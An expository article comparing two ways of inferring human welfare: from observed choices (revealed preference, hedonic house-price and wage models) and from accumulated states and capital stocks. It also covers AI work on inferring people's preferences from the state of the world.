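# Inferring Human Welfare from Accumulated Outcomes Instead of Observed Choices, in Economics and AI

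## How outcomes differ from choices as evidence of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Nobody can observe it directly, so a government that wants to know whether a new park or a new tax makes people better off has to infer the answer from something else. Since about the middle of the twentieth century, most economists have used choices. If someone buys one thing when she could have bought another, she presumably expects to be better off with it. A smaller tradition in economics uses accumulated outcomes, which are states of the world that many past actions and events have left behind, such as a city's buildings, the price of its land, the contents of its homes, and the height of its adults. Some AI researchers similarly try to infer what people value from the condition of a lived-in room or from large bodies of text, so that a machine can act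 on those values without a complete list of instructions.

What counts as good evidence of welfare depends partly on what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that. They usually sort the theories into three families, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry. Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps friendship or knowledge, are good for a person for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" illustrates the difference between hedonism and the desire theory. Someone who plugs into it for life has the experience of writing a great novel while writing nothing. Her life may be going very well by a hedonist's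 standard, but not by a desire theorist's, because she wanted to write a novel and hasn't. To judge her welfare, a hedonist would therefore want a record of her experiences, and a desire theorist would want a record of what she wanted and got. An objective list theorist could start with evidence about her friendships.

### What choices reveal

Economists settled on desires largely for practical reasons. Pleasure and pain are private, which makes them hard to measure and even harder to compare between people. Preferences looked easier to study because a person's choices could reveal them. The American economist Paul Samuelson made this idea precise in 1938. Economists of the time had stopped claiming to know by introspection how much "utility", or satisfaction, a good gives someone, but they still drew indifference curves, which show the combinations of goods a person likes equally. Samuelson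 objected that they knew the shape of those curves by introspection too, if they knew it at all. He wanted a theory free of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept", as quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes. His work led to revealed preference, the practice of inferring what someone prefers from what she chooses when other options are available.

A shopper has \$12 to spend on coffee and juice, and an economist asks what she would buy under each of two price lists. Under list A, a coffee costs \$1 and a juice \$2, and she picks 2 coffees and 5 juices. Under list B, a coffee costs \$2 and a juice \$1, and she picks 5 coffees and 2 juices. Each basket uses up the \$12. At list A's prices, the second basket would have cost \$9, so she could have afforded it, and picking the first implies that she prefers the first. At list B's prices, the first basket would have cost \$9, so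 picking the second implies the opposite preference. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that anyone who picks basket *x* when she could have afforded *y* never picks *y* when she could afford *x*.

If she had taken 1 coffee and 10 juices under list B, her choices would not conflict. That basket would have cost \$21 under list A, more than she could spend, so we can infer how she ranks the two baskets only from her second choice, when she could have bought the first basket for \$9 and didn't.

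Preferences can also form longer circles, in which someone prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a person's purchases are consistent with a stable, well-behaved ranking of baskets if and only if they contain no circles of any length, a condition called the strong axiom. If a finite set of purchases meets this condition, an economist can construct a utility function that fits them all.

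The appeal is easy to see. The economist needs prices, budgets and purchases, and never has to ask anyone how she feels. Choices also yield a measure in money. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for something, so someone who buys a concert ticket at \$40 and would refuse it at \$60 has a willingness to pay somewhere between. A planner can add such sums across a whole town and set the total against the cost of a concert hall. (The sums give more weight to the wishes of the rich, who can give up more.)

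Economists need a further assumption to get from a ranking of baskets to a measure of welfare. Dalton and Ghosal write that standard practice treats the preferences that choices reveal as identical to the preferences that represent the person's best interest. It would be unfair to blame all of this on Samuelson. He wrote in 1948 that the "individual guinea-pig" reveals his preferences by his behaviour in the market, provided that he has a consistent pattern of preferences to reveal. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) also argues against the familiar view that the young Samuelson wanted to purge utility from economics. By Moscati's account, from around mid-1938 Samuelson favoured a theory of choice built on ordinal utility, in which people rank options without attaching amounts of satisfaction to them.

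### What an observer of choices has to know

Without the two price lists, the five coffees and two juices reveal nothing about what the shopper would rather have had. The observer has to know the options, and identifying them is harder than reading a menu. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) imagine a perfectly rational person whose satisfaction depends on which options she had as well as on what she got. She would be happier with a painful death than with a cake if someone imposed the outcome on her, but whenever she can choose, she takes the cake. No record of her choices could expose her preference about imposed outcomes. Offering her a choice between "only death" and "only cake" doesn't help, because both outcomes are then available to her again and she takes the cake. Nobody believes such a person exists, but economists have to exclude her by assumption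 because behaviour gives them no grounds for doing so. Köszegi and Rabin conclude that every inference from choice to welfare rests on some assumption of this kind, even when people make no mistakes.

A choice is also poor evidence of welfare when the chooser doesn't know what the options are like. Philosophers illustrate this with an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He may stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of either life outside. An observer who sees only his choice cannot tell that it is a poor guide to which life would be best for him.

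Household spending diaries are a weak test of whether people choose consistently, as Sippel (1994) explains in *An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Families underreport what they buy. Their tastes may change over the months of the survey, so an apparent contradiction may only be a change of mind. Incomes also tend to rise from year to year while relative prices barely move. Each year's options then include all of the last year's, so even a shopper who picks at random will pass. Goods that last cause further errors. An economist who looks only at purchases will misread a week in which a family buys no meat because its freezer is full.

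Sippel therefore ran the test in a laboratory in Bonn. Each student had to spend an hour there with nothing to do except consume what they had ordered from a list of eight goods, including music videos, a computer game, magazines, cola and sweets. The students filled in ten order sheets with different prices and budgets, almost at the same time, so their tastes had little chance to change. A draw from a bingo cage then determined which one sheet counted. In the first run, 11 of 12 students violated the weak axiom, and in the second, 22 of 30 did.

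The violations were mostly small. Each student's ten choices allowed 45 comparisons, and the median student in the second run broke the strong axiom in only 2 of them. Sippel also tried a more lenient rule, under which a chosen basket counts as preferred only to baskets that would have cost no more than 95% of what the student spent. Under that rule, only 1 student in the first run and 3 in the second were still inconsistent. Sippel was wary of the lenient rule because a looser test also detects fewer real contradictions. He took his results as support for the view that human rationality has limits. The results are still moderately encouraging for anyone who wants to learn about welfare, because the students' orders clearly reflected their likes and dislikes, though with some noise.

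### Being well fed

The full freezer complicates the test because it is a stock, an amount that exists at a moment, while the family's purchases are a flow, an amount per week or per year. Irving Fisher based his account of capital on this distinction in *The nature of capital and income* (1906). He defined capital as a stock of wealth at an instant and income as the flow of services from that wealth over a period, so a house is capital and the shelter it provides this year is income.

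Economists usually apply revealed preference to flows. Gross national product is also a flow, roughly a year's total production. Kenneth Boulding's *Economics of the Coming Spaceship Earth* (1966) argues that this focus on flows is mistaken. In a "cowboy economy", with endless plains to exploit and pollute, throughput, the quantity of material that passes from mine to dump, is a plausible measure of success. A "spaceman economy" has to live within a closed system, so its people would want to keep throughput low and would judge success by the condition of the total capital stock, in which Boulding included human bodies and minds.

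Boulding then asked whether the good thing is eating or being well fed. He leaned towards being well fed. People eat, he suggested, mainly to keep their bodies in a certain condition, and he extended this account to things that look like pure flows. Someone goes to a concert to restore a state of mind that might be called "just having gone to a concert", and goes again when that state has worn off enough. A person in whom it fades quickly goes to more concerts than a person in whom it fades slowly, but on this view is no better off for going more often. Similarly, if clothes never wore out and houses never decayed, people would consume less and be better off.

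In a steady state, the stock of a good equals the flow of purchases multiplied by how long each item lasts. If two men each always have one pair of shoes, but the first man's shoes last one year and the second man's last five, the first buys a pair every year and the second buys a pair every five years on average. If every pair costs the same, the first man's footwear consumption in the national accounts will be five times the second's, although the shoes keep both men's feet dry.

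Boulding was not fully convinced by his own argument. If being well fed were all that mattered, a person should welcome an operation that let her restore all her bodily tissues by intravenous feeding while she slept, but he questioned whether anyone would want it. He allowed that there may be "a certain virtue in throughput itself", in growing food and in eating it. Variety also troubled him, because people travel and change what they eat, and someone who wanted only to keep a good condition constant would have no reason to do either. He called the question unsolved and complained that other economists had not responded at all to his two earlier articles on the subject, from 1945 and 1949–50.

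The intravenous case seems to defeat the strong version of the claim, that welfare simply is a stock. A hedonist will say that enjoying the dinner was what mattered. A desire theorist will say that it depends on what the sleeper wanted, and most people want dinner. Boulding's argument works better against the opposite error of counting every act of replacement as a gain, and some economists now value a society's stocks directly, under the name of comprehensive wealth. An observer can also use a stock as evidence of welfare without supposing that welfare consists in it. A doctor who sees a well-nourished child learns something about the child's past meals, whether the good lay in the meals or in the nourishment.

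### From a state back to the values behind it

Using a stock as evidence means reasoning backwards from a state of the world to the people who produced it. That state depends on four things: people's values (what they were trying to bring about), their constraints (such as money, law and time), their mistakes, and the dynamics (the rules by which the world changes with and without human action). An observer who wants to infer only the values has to allow for the other three, by asking how probable the state would be if people held certain values and how probable it would be if they did not.

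Consider a garden full of flowers. A visitor has never met the owner and starts with even odds on whether she values flowers. Suppose that flowers of this kind need tending. If the owner values them, the probability of finding a garden full of them is 0.8; if she doesn't, it is 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the probability that she values them becomes

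0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.89.

The visitor's confidence that the owner values the flowers rises from 50% to 89%. If the flowers grow wild instead, the garden will be full of them with probability 0.9 if the owner values them, and with probability 0.8 if she doesn't, since getting rid of them would mean digging them up. The same calculation then gives 0.45 ÷ 0.85, or about 53%. The flowers may look identical in the two cases, but the strength of the inference depends on how much likelier they are if the owner values them than if she doesn't. They are eight times as likely when they need tending, but only about 1.1 times as likely when they grow wild.

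A visitor who knows no botany, and gives even odds to the two kinds of flower whatever the owner's tastes, has to average over them. The probability of seeing such a garden is then 0.85 if the owner values flowers and 0.45 if she doesn't, so the visitor concludes there is a 65% chance that she values them. The result also depends on what the visitor believed beforehand. If only one owner in ten in this town cares about flowers, a visitor who knows the garden needs tending puts the chance at 47% instead of 89%.

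A bare garden is also evidence of whether its owner cares for flowers, and sometimes stronger evidence than a full one. Where flowers grow wild, a bare garden lowers the visitor's estimate that the owner cares for them from 50% to 33%, because somebody probably cleared it, while a full garden raises the estimate by only three points. Where flowers need tending, bare soil lowers it to 18%. Constraints can weaken this evidence. If watering is banned, for example, even a devoted gardener might have bare soil with probability 0.85, compared with 0.95 for an indifferent one. A visitor who knows about the ban then lowers the estimate only to 47%, while one who doesn't will conclude with some confidence, but without good reason, that the owner doesn't care for flowers. Mistakes can mislead the visitor in the same way, because an enthusiast who plants everything in the wrong soil ends up with much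 the same bare bed as a neighbour who never planted at all.

AI researchers have written this reasoning out in general form. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have already arranged the places they act in to suit themselves, so that the arrangement carries information about what they want. The formula they used, which *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) restates, is

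P(*s* | *r*) = the sum of P(*h* | *r*) over every history *h* that ends in *s*.

Here *s* is the state that the observer finds, and *r* is a hypothesis about what people value, written as a rule that scores each state. To find how probable the garden is under *r*, the observer calculates how likely people with those values were to live through each history that could have produced it, then adds up the results. Constraints and dynamics determine which histories are possible. The assumption about how closely people's actions follow their values allows for mistakes.

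An observer can infer a person's mistakes along with their preferences, instead of assuming the mistakes are already known. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers a simulated person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from her movements around a simple grid. But once false beliefs and biases are possible, a handful of actions often fits several quite different sets of preferences, and the program can only estimate how plausible each one is. An observer who sees only the final state, and has no other information that the program lacks, can do no better on average, because the full history includes the final state.

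Choices and outcomes overlap, though. People make prices by buying and selling, and they make stocks by building, saving, planting and throwing away. Boulding described capital as "frozen knowledge", and by knowledge he meant people's valuations and motives as well as their picture of the facts. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats a state as itself a choice, as though people had picked it from all the states they might have ended up in. The difference lies in what the observer sees. An economist with a till receipt and the shop's price list knows the basket, the alternatives and, with luck, the buyer's budget. The visitor to the garden sees only the flowers, and has to make assumptions about what else the owner could have grown, what it would have cost, and whether this owner or the previous one did the planting. But the flowers also reflect years of decisions that nobody wrote down.

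Receipts do not always give the economist as much of an advantage as that comparison suggests. Isaac's notes describe a consumer who forms habits, so that what she drinks this year changes what she will want next year. If she is rational, she foresees this and plans her consumption over her whole life. Her thousands of purchases then amount to one choice from one lifetime budget. Even with every receipt, the economist may therefore be looking at a single outcome, like the visitor, with no second choice to check it against for consistency.

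## Estimating what people value from house prices and wages

A house price is partly a record of choice and partly an accumulated outcome. The buyer picked that house over others she could have afforded, but the prices she faced came from thousands of other households' bids and from decades of building. Economists use house prices to estimate how much people value things that are not sold separately, such as clean air, quiet and good schools. Suppose two houses are alike except that one is on a quieter street and sells for \$10,000 more. Presumably the buyer of the quieter house valued the quiet at \$10,000 or more, and the buyer of the noisier one valued it at most that much.

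A hedonic model extends this reasoning to a whole market by splitting the price of each house into prices for its features and surroundings. In the 1920s, Frederick Waugh similarly explained the prices of vegetables by their qualities. Sherwin Rosen worked out in 1974 what such prices imply about buyers' preferences, and researchers have since applied the method thousands of times. *Best Practices for Using Hedonic Property Value Models* (Bishop, Kuminoff and colleagues, 2020) describes how economists now use these models.

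### From sale prices to willingness to pay

The economist starts with a local condition that buyers can observe, such as traffic noise, and measures it at every house. She then has to find differences in that condition that arose independently of the other things buyers pay for, which is usually the hardest part. For instance, if wealthy families move to places with clean air and then vote to spend more on schools, clean air and good schools end up in the same neighbourhoods. If she leaves out the schools, she will overestimate the value of the air. One remedy is to compare houses on either side of a boundary, such as the edge of a school's catchment area, where the school changes but the surroundings mostly do not. Another is to compare prices before and after a change that came from outside the neighbourhood, such as a new national regulation.

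Next she collects sale prices, along with the size, age and other features of each house, and drops sales that look wrong. Economists commonly exclude sales between people with the same surname, who may be relatives trading at a favourable price, and data entry errors such as a house with 1,800 bedrooms. She then fits a price function, an equation that predicts the price of a house from its features and its noise level. The slope of this function with respect to noise gives the extra price of a house that is one decibel quieter but otherwise identical. Finally, she interprets this slope as the buyer's marginal willingness to pay, the most the buyer would pay for a little more quiet.

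The final step assumes that buyers choose well. Suppose that one decibel less noise adds \$2,000 to the price of the kind of house a buyer is considering. If she would pay \$3,000 for that decibel, she should look for a slightly quieter house. If she would pay only \$1,500, she should take a slightly noisier one and keep the difference. She has no reason to look further only when the next decibel is worth exactly what it costs. In symbols, she picks the amount of quiet *q* that gives her the most satisfaction *u*(*y* − *p*(*q*), *q*), where *y* is her income and *p*(*q*) is the price of the house. At the best choice,

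slope of *p* at *q* = (satisfaction from a little more quiet) ÷ (satisfaction from one more dollar to spend on other things).

The right-hand side is the buyer's marginal willingness to pay, in dollars. Buyers with different tastes and incomes choose houses at different points on the price function, and the slope at each house is the marginal willingness to pay of the buyer who chose it.

House prices can be used to estimate how much people mind noise if buyers know what they are buying, can live where they like, and can find houses at every noise level. Moving doesn't have to be free. If it costs the same to move to any house in the city, the cost doesn't affect which one a household picks once it has decided to move. Discrimination is a bigger problem, because if sellers or landlords turn a family away from the quiet streets, the noise outside its home is poor evidence of how much it minds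 noise.

The slope also measures the value of only small changes. Suppose a council wants to make the buyer's street ten decibels quieter. She would pay at most \$20,000 for this, or ten times \$2,000, because each further decibel is probably worth less to her than the one before. The lower limit is zero, because she could have made the same purchase while caring very little about any further quiet. If the street became ten decibels noisier instead, she would pay at least \$20,000 to prevent it, but we couldn't infer an upper limit from her purchase.

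A second purchase narrows the range. Suppose the same family later moves, after prices have changed, to a house ten decibels quieter, where one more decibel of quiet costs \$500. If its tastes and income have not changed, and the value of each further decibel falls in a straight line, the ten decibels are worth ten times the average of \$2,000 and \$500, or \$12,500. Bishop and colleagues report that Bishop and Timmins used this method for air quality in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that willingness to pay varied considerably between households.

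A house is a durable asset, so its price reflects the quiet that buyers expect over many years. At an interest rate of 5%, a \$2,000 premium for a quiet house is equivalent to \$100 a year. Buyers' expectations can distort the estimate. If they expect a new bypass to take the lorries away soon, they may pay almost as much for a noisy house as for a quiet one, and an economist who measures only current noise will wrongly conclude that they hardly mind noise.

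### Adding wages

House prices alone may be enough to estimate what people value within one city, because a household can usually move across town without changing jobs. Between cities, people accept lower wages as well as higher rents to live somewhere pleasant. Jennifer Roback modeled this in 1982, with both workers and firms choosing where to locate. If workers were better off in one town than in another, more of them would move there, pushing rents up and wages down until nobody gained by moving.

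Suppose the same kind of house rents for 2,400 a year more in a pleasant seaside town than in a less pleasant town, and the same kind of job pays 1,500 a year less. Someone who lives there gives up 2,400 + 1,500 = 3,900 a year, which is the implied value of the seaside town's pleasantness. An economist who looked only at rents would miss more than a third of this value. The figure applies to someone indifferent between the towns, and people who love the sea may value living beside it at far more than 3,900.

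How the value divides between rents and wages depends on whether the amenity makes firms more productive. If sea air doesn't, firms in the pleasant town pay more for their premises and can compete only if they pay lower wages. But a natural harbour might both please residents and make firms more productive, which would raise wages there. To estimate what the harbour is worth to residents, the economist would then have to subtract the extra wages from the extra rent. Rents can also be low for reasons largely unrelated to how pleasant a place is, as in declining cities, where many jobs have gone but the houses remain.

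Moving costs weaken the inference much more between cities than within them, since a long move often means changing jobs and leaving family and friends. Suppose that moving between the two towns costs the equivalent of 3,000 a year. Someone in the pleasant town would save 3,900 a year by leaving, minus the 3,000 moving cost, so if she stays, we can infer only that she values its pleasantness at 900 a year or more. Someone in the other town would give up 3,900 a year by moving to the pleasant one, plus the 3,000 moving cost, so if he stays, he values its pleasantness at no more than 6,900 a year. Anyone who values the pleasantness at between 900 and 6,900 a year will stay in whichever town they were born in.

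People who do move reveal more about their tastes. A person who moves to the pleasant town values it at 6,900 or more, and one who moves away values it at 900 or less. But movers may be unusual, so their tastes may not be a good guide to those of people who stayed.

### What cleaner air did to house prices

A recession can clean the air by shutting factories while also lowering house prices, so an economist who only compares air quality with house prices may conclude that people don't value clean air. Chay and Greenstone (2005), in *Does air quality matter?*, avoided this problem by using the American Clean Air Act. Under the act, the federal government capped the concentration of airborne particulates, such as soot and dust, and imposed strict rules on polluters in counties that exceeded the cap. Pollution fell substantially in these "nonattainment" counties, and house prices rose.

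Chay and Greenstone used nonattainment status as an instrumental variable, something that changes pollution and affects house prices only through that change. They essentially divided the extra rise in house prices in regulated counties by the extra fall in pollution there. For example, if pollution fell by ten units more in regulated counties than in others, and house prices rose by 5% more, each unit of cleaner air would be worth 0.5% of the price of a house. They compared changes between 1970 and 1980. An earlier version of the paper, Chay and Greenstone (1998), estimated that a reduction of one unit raised home values by 0.7% to 1.5%, or \$700 to \$1,500 on a \$100,000 house. Ordinary comparisons of clean and dirty places gave much smaller estimates, which varied with the details of the calculation.

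This is good evidence that people will pay for cleaner air, but the amount is less certain. Bishop and colleagues note that the house values came from residents' guesses about what their homes would sell for, and that the study used only the median for each county. Chay and Greenstone had to assume that a single price function held across the United States for a decade, although a family in Ohio could not move to a house in California without giving up its jobs. The strict rules may also have affected prices in other ways. If some factory workers lost their jobs because of the rules, house prices would have risen by less than people valued the cleaner air.

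House prices may also leave out some of the harm that pollution does. *The True Cost of Air Pollution* (Sullivan 2016) puts Chay and Greenstone's estimate of willingness to pay at \$191 for a one-unit reduction, compared with \$233 to \$260 in an earlier review of house-price studies. Those earlier figures were a fraction of the cost of the deaths that particulates cause. Sullivan calls this a puzzle, because house prices do respond to crime, school funding and the risk of childhood cancer. One possible explanation is that people care less about particulates than the health effects would suggest. Another is that buyers don't know particulates shorten lives, so they don't pay to avoid the danger even if they highly value living longer.

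### Prices before and after a change

Chay and Greenstone measured capitalisation, the change in property prices that follows a change in local conditions. If the change in conditions is tiny, capitalisation equals marginal willingness to pay. Allen Klaiber and Kerry Smith showed, in work described in ASU News' *New DCDC publication* (2013), that for larger changes it may match neither what people would have paid before nor what they would pay afterwards. A large clean-up changes what every household in the market can choose from, which shifts the price function.

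Kuminoff and Pope (2014), in *Do "Capitalization Effects" for Public Goods Reveal the Public's Willingness to Pay?*, explain how estimates from house prices can go wrong. In their numerical example, a local public good, such as school quality, improves by 3 units on average. Households would pay an average of \$15 for one more unit before the improvement and about \$12 after it, since they now have more. An economist who compares how much house prices rose with how much each area improved gets an estimate outside that range, either \$18.12 per unit if the worst areas improved most or \$6.03 if the best areas did.

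We can reproduce both results almost exactly. When the worst areas improve most, a house that gains one unit more than another has typically started two units behind it. The price of every unit has fallen by \$3, so the house that started behind loses \$6 less on the quality it already had. It also gains \$12 for its extra unit, for a total of \$18. When the best areas improve most, the house that gains an extra unit has typically started two units ahead, so it loses \$6 more on the quality it already had, and the total is only \$6. If improvement is unrelated to where an area started, these errors cancel out. The estimate in Kuminoff and Pope's example is then \$12.08, very close to what people would pay after the change.

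The shifts in real markets can be large. Kuminoff and Pope studied school quality in five American metropolitan areas in the 2003 and 2007 school years, when schools were under pressure from the No Child Left Behind Act to raise their test scores. They compared houses within 0.2 miles of a school boundary with houses just across it. In Fairfax, Virginia, their estimates imply that a school with test scores 10% higher added about 1% to the price of a house in 2003 and about 4% in 2007. In Portland, Oregon, the same difference in scores added about 2% in 2003 and only 0.3% in 2007. They concluded that capitalisation understated parents' willingness to pay by as much as 75%. Simple comparisons at one date don't avoid the problem, because Bishop and colleagues report that those erred by 94% in the other direction.

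Banzhaf (2019), in *Difference-in-Differences Hedonics*, agrees that capitalisation can mix two sets of prices, but argues that it can still give a lower bound on the benefit. Suppose two identical houses near different toxic waste sites each sell for \$200,000, and a government programme then cleans up several sites, including the one near the first house but not the one near the second. The first house's price rises to \$215,000, while the second's falls to \$190,000 because buyers now have more clean neighbourhoods to choose from. The first house has gained \$15,000, but it is now worth \$25,000 more than the second.

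The family in the first house could save \$25,000 by moving to the second. If it stays, living away from the waste must be worth at least that much to it. Samuelson reasoned the same way about a shopper's baskets. Banzhaf proves that the sum of these price differences over all the cleaned-up houses is no greater than the programme's total benefit to households and landlords, even if prices shift across the city and people move in response.

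The proof requires that cleaning up one more house does not noticeably change the price of any other, and that landlords do not lose money overall on the alterations they make in response to the programme. To estimate the differences, the economist must also assume that, after allowing for how the houses differed at the start, prices near the cleaned-up sites would have followed the same path as prices near the remaining sites if there had been no cleanup. In Kuminoff and Pope's example, an economist who allowed for each area's starting quality would recover roughly the \$12 that people would pay after the change.

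Moving costs seem to be a problem here too, because the family might stay just to avoid them. Banzhaf's result still holds, but only because he includes moving costs in the compensation a household would want for giving up the improvement. His lower bound therefore applies to the programme's benefit to people who have already settled around it. It is less clearly a measure of how much they value clean surroundings for their own sake.

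Banzhaf could calculate the true benefit in his simulations, and the lower bound was 92% of it for small improvements and as little as 75% for larger ones. He applied the method to the fall in toxic emissions in southern California between 1995 and 2000, which he valued at about \$8 billion or more. If a clean-up costs less than the lower bound, the government can be fairly confident that it was worth doing. If it costs more, it may or may not have been worth doing. An earlier version, *Panel Data Hedonics* (Banzhaf, 2015), explains that prices from before the change can give an upper bound. For example, if the price per unit was \$15 before the change and \$12 after it, and conditions improved by 3 units at every house, the benefit would be between \$36 and \$45 per house.

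### The price of getting in

Banzhaf and Mangum (2026), in *Capitalization as a Two-Part Tariff*, a working paper from North Carolina State University, argue that buyers pay partly for the size and quality of a house and partly for a "ticket", a fixed amount for living in the neighbourhood. Most hedonic studies instead assume that a better neighbourhood raises every house's price by the same percentage, which Banzhaf and Mangum argue is often wrong. Under that assumption, a good school that adds \$4,000 to a \$100,000 house adds \$16,000 to a \$400,000 house nearby, so the family in the more expensive house seems to value the school four times as much.

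Tickets arise when something limits the number of homes. If developers could divide land as they liked, they would split large plots until small ones no longer cost more per square metre. Planning rules often forbid this, so the right to have a plot of any size in the neighbourhood has its own price. That price rises when the school improves and more families want to move in. Old building patterns can have the same effect, since houses and property lines last a long time.

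Suppose the good school adds a flat \$10,000 to the price of each house. An economist who assumes the premium is a single percentage could fit the \$20,000 total with 4%, which gives the \$4,000 and \$16,000 above. She would understate what the family in the small house paid for the school by \$6,000 and overstate what the family in the large house paid by the same amount.

Banzhaf and Mangum tested the idea on 17.3 million American home sales from 2005 to 2012. They used elementary school attendance zones to divide 141 housing markets into more than 23,000 neighbourhoods, and estimated a ticket and a price per unit of housing in each. They also built an index of local conditions from test scores, distance to the city centre, hazardous waste sites and smog. In a typical market, a median-sized home costs \$40,200 more in a neighbourhood three quarters of the way up the index than in one a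 quarter of the way up, and \$31,100 of the difference is the ticket. In markets with noticeably stricter planning rules, the ticket part rises to \$42,200.

The effect on estimates of willingness to pay is smaller. Banzhaf and Mangum used houses near school boundaries to value a one-standard-deviation improvement in test scores, which would take an average school to about the top sixth. For smaller homes, a quarter of the way up the range of sizes, the usual method gives \$5,790 to \$6,080, and the methods that allow for tickets give \$6,270 to \$6,490. For larger homes, three quarters of the way up, the usual method gives \$7,970 to \$8,320, and the others give \$7,230 to \$7,420. The usual method therefore undervalues the improvement for people in small homes and overvalues it for people in large ones, by roughly a tenth or less in most of these comparisons.

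That could still change who seems to gain from a policy. Banzhaf and Mangum simulated a small improvement in all below-average schools. In the typical city, homes smaller than the median received 51% to 54% of the benefit by the usual method, and 58% to 63% after accounting for tickets. They conclude that the usual method generally understates what poorer households would pay. But they infer who is poor from the size of the home, and a small house may belong to a wealthy retired couple. The sales also leave out families who would have liked the school but could not afford the ticket. Willingness to pay also gives less weight to people with less money.

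### Signs of a bad estimate

Buyers may not know about a hazard. A small effect on prices is then consistent with their not minding it and with their never having heard of it, and an economist cannot tell these apart from the prices alone. A useful test is what happens when information arrives and nothing else changes. Bishop and colleagues describe a study by Jaren Pope in which house prices around an international airport adjusted after a new law required estate agents to disclose the noise. The planes were no louder than before, so some earlier buyers had presumably paid too much for noisy houses. (Economists have also studied noise by asking people near airports how satisfied they are with their lives.)

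Surveys can test buyers' knowledge more directly. In one that Bishop and colleagues cite, residents of places more prone to flooding were more likely to underestimate the risk of a flood. But another study found that buyers understood how much it would cost to heat a house with oil or with gas. Economists therefore have to check what buyers know about each hazard separately.

Economists can often detect the influence of omitted features by comparing houses that are closer together. In Kuminoff and Pope's results for Portland in 2003, a 10% higher test score was associated with a 4.4% higher house price when they compared houses near school boundaries across the whole metropolitan area. When they compared only houses near the same boundary, the figure fell to 1.9%. More than half of the apparent value of better schools therefore seems to have come from other features of their neighbourhoods.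 In Fairfax the same adjustment made almost no difference, which suggests that the simple comparison there had left out little that mattered.

Even neighbours on opposite sides of a school boundary may differ in more than their school. Maheshri and Whaley (2024) looked for sudden changes at five types of boundary in the 2020 United States census and found them in many neighbourhood characteristics. This could happen because people choose which side to live on. Wealthier families may buy on the side with the better school and then pay for better parks. A later buyer there then pays for the school, the parks and the neighbours together. An economist can include the neighbours' incomes and education in the price function, but some differences are not in the data.

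Researchers can also choose the wrong shape for the price function. Markets with varied buyers and sellers almost never produce a straight line, and Bishop and colleagues recommend curves because they give more accurate estimates. Using neighbourhood medians can hide the effect of a change. Hazardous waste sites in the United States tend to lie near the cheapest houses in a neighbourhood, so a clean-up may raise the prices of those houses a lot but barely change the median price. Economists found lower benefits when they used median prices than when they used individual sales.

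If an estimate changes greatly when the economist tries another reasonable curve, it probably depends too much on the choice of curve. The tickets that Banzhaf and Mangum estimate may have this problem. A ticket is in principle the price of a house with no size at all, and because no such house is sold, they had to infer it by extending their curves below the smallest houses in the data. They defend their estimates by pointing out that tickets respond more strongly to local conditions where planning rules are stricter, which would be surprising if the tickets were only a product of the curve.

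## Valuing a society's stocks of capital

Economists can use house prices to estimate what people will pay for cleaner air in one city, but not to find out whether a whole country is running down the capital it inherited. If a country cuts down its forests and sells the timber, its gross national product (GNP) rises while its stock of forest shrinks. Boulding wanted to judge an economy by the condition of its total capital stock, but adding forests to factories requires a price for each. Comprehensive wealth, or inclusive wealth, is the value of all of a society's capital, including nature and people's skills and health. Economists value each kind of capital at a price that reflects its contribution to welfare, and most of the difficulty is in finding those prices.

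### Income or wealth

GNP became prominent in the 1930s, when governments needed an index of economic activity during the Depression. People came to treat it as a measure of welfare only after the Second World War, according to Dasgupta's *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts* (2008). Dasgupta thinks its deepest problem is the word "gross", because GNP doesn't subtract capital that wears out or gets used up. Net national product (NNP) does, and in a closed economy it equals consumption plus net investment, which is everything added to the capital stock minus everything lost from it.

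Samuelson (1961), in *The Evaluation of 'Social Income'*, rejected every measure of current income, including net national product (NNP), and held that only something like wealth comes close to measuring welfare. To compare two economies properly, we would have to compare everything their people will enjoy from now on. We cannot observe that, and a single year's income seems a poor guide to it.

The American economist Martin Weitzman replied in 1976 that income and wealth are two sides of the same coin. Suppose a country's capital is worth 2,400 and earns 5% a year, so its NNP is 120. It consumes 100 and invests 20. Its capital then grows by 20 ÷ 2,400, or about 0.83% a year, and if it keeps saving the same share of its income, its consumption grows at that rate too. The present value of all its future consumption is

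100 ÷ (0.05 − 0.0083) ≈ 2,400.

Consumption of 120 a year forever would be worth the same amount, since 120 ÷ 0.05 = 2,400. A statistician can therefore calculate the present value of all future consumption from this year's NNP and the rate of return alone.

The result depends on strong assumptions, which Weitzman himself called "heroic" in *Some Theoretical Connections Among Wealth, Income, Sustainability, and Accounting* (2016). It assumes that there is one consumption good, the rate of return never changes, the economy wastes nothing, and every kind of capital has the right price. It also assumes that welfare rises in proportion to consumption, so an extra meal is worth as much to a rich generation as to a poor one. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Welfare Accounting* (2001), Weitzman dropped the assumptions of a single good and proportional welfare by adding consumer surplus, the amount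 by which what people would pay for goods exceeds what they do pay. He still had to assume that the economy follows the best path open to it.

Few economies do. Suppose 30 of the 100 units the country consumes are fish from a sea that nobody owns. The fish won't grow back, and each would have been worth as much left in the sea as on a plate. Because fish in the sea have no market price, the national accounts still show net investment of 20. True net investment is 20 − 30 = −10, and true NNP is 90. Although its official accounts show it getting richer, the country is getting poorer because it consumes 10 more than its income.

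Dasgupta rejects the claim that NNP measures well-being, except when nothing that affects well-being changes over time. He does accept an older use of NNP as a benchmark for consumption, which he traces to the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl in 1933. If we value everything correctly, wealth grows when consumption is below NNP and shrinks when consumption is above it. The fishing country consumes more than its NNP, so its wealth shrinks.

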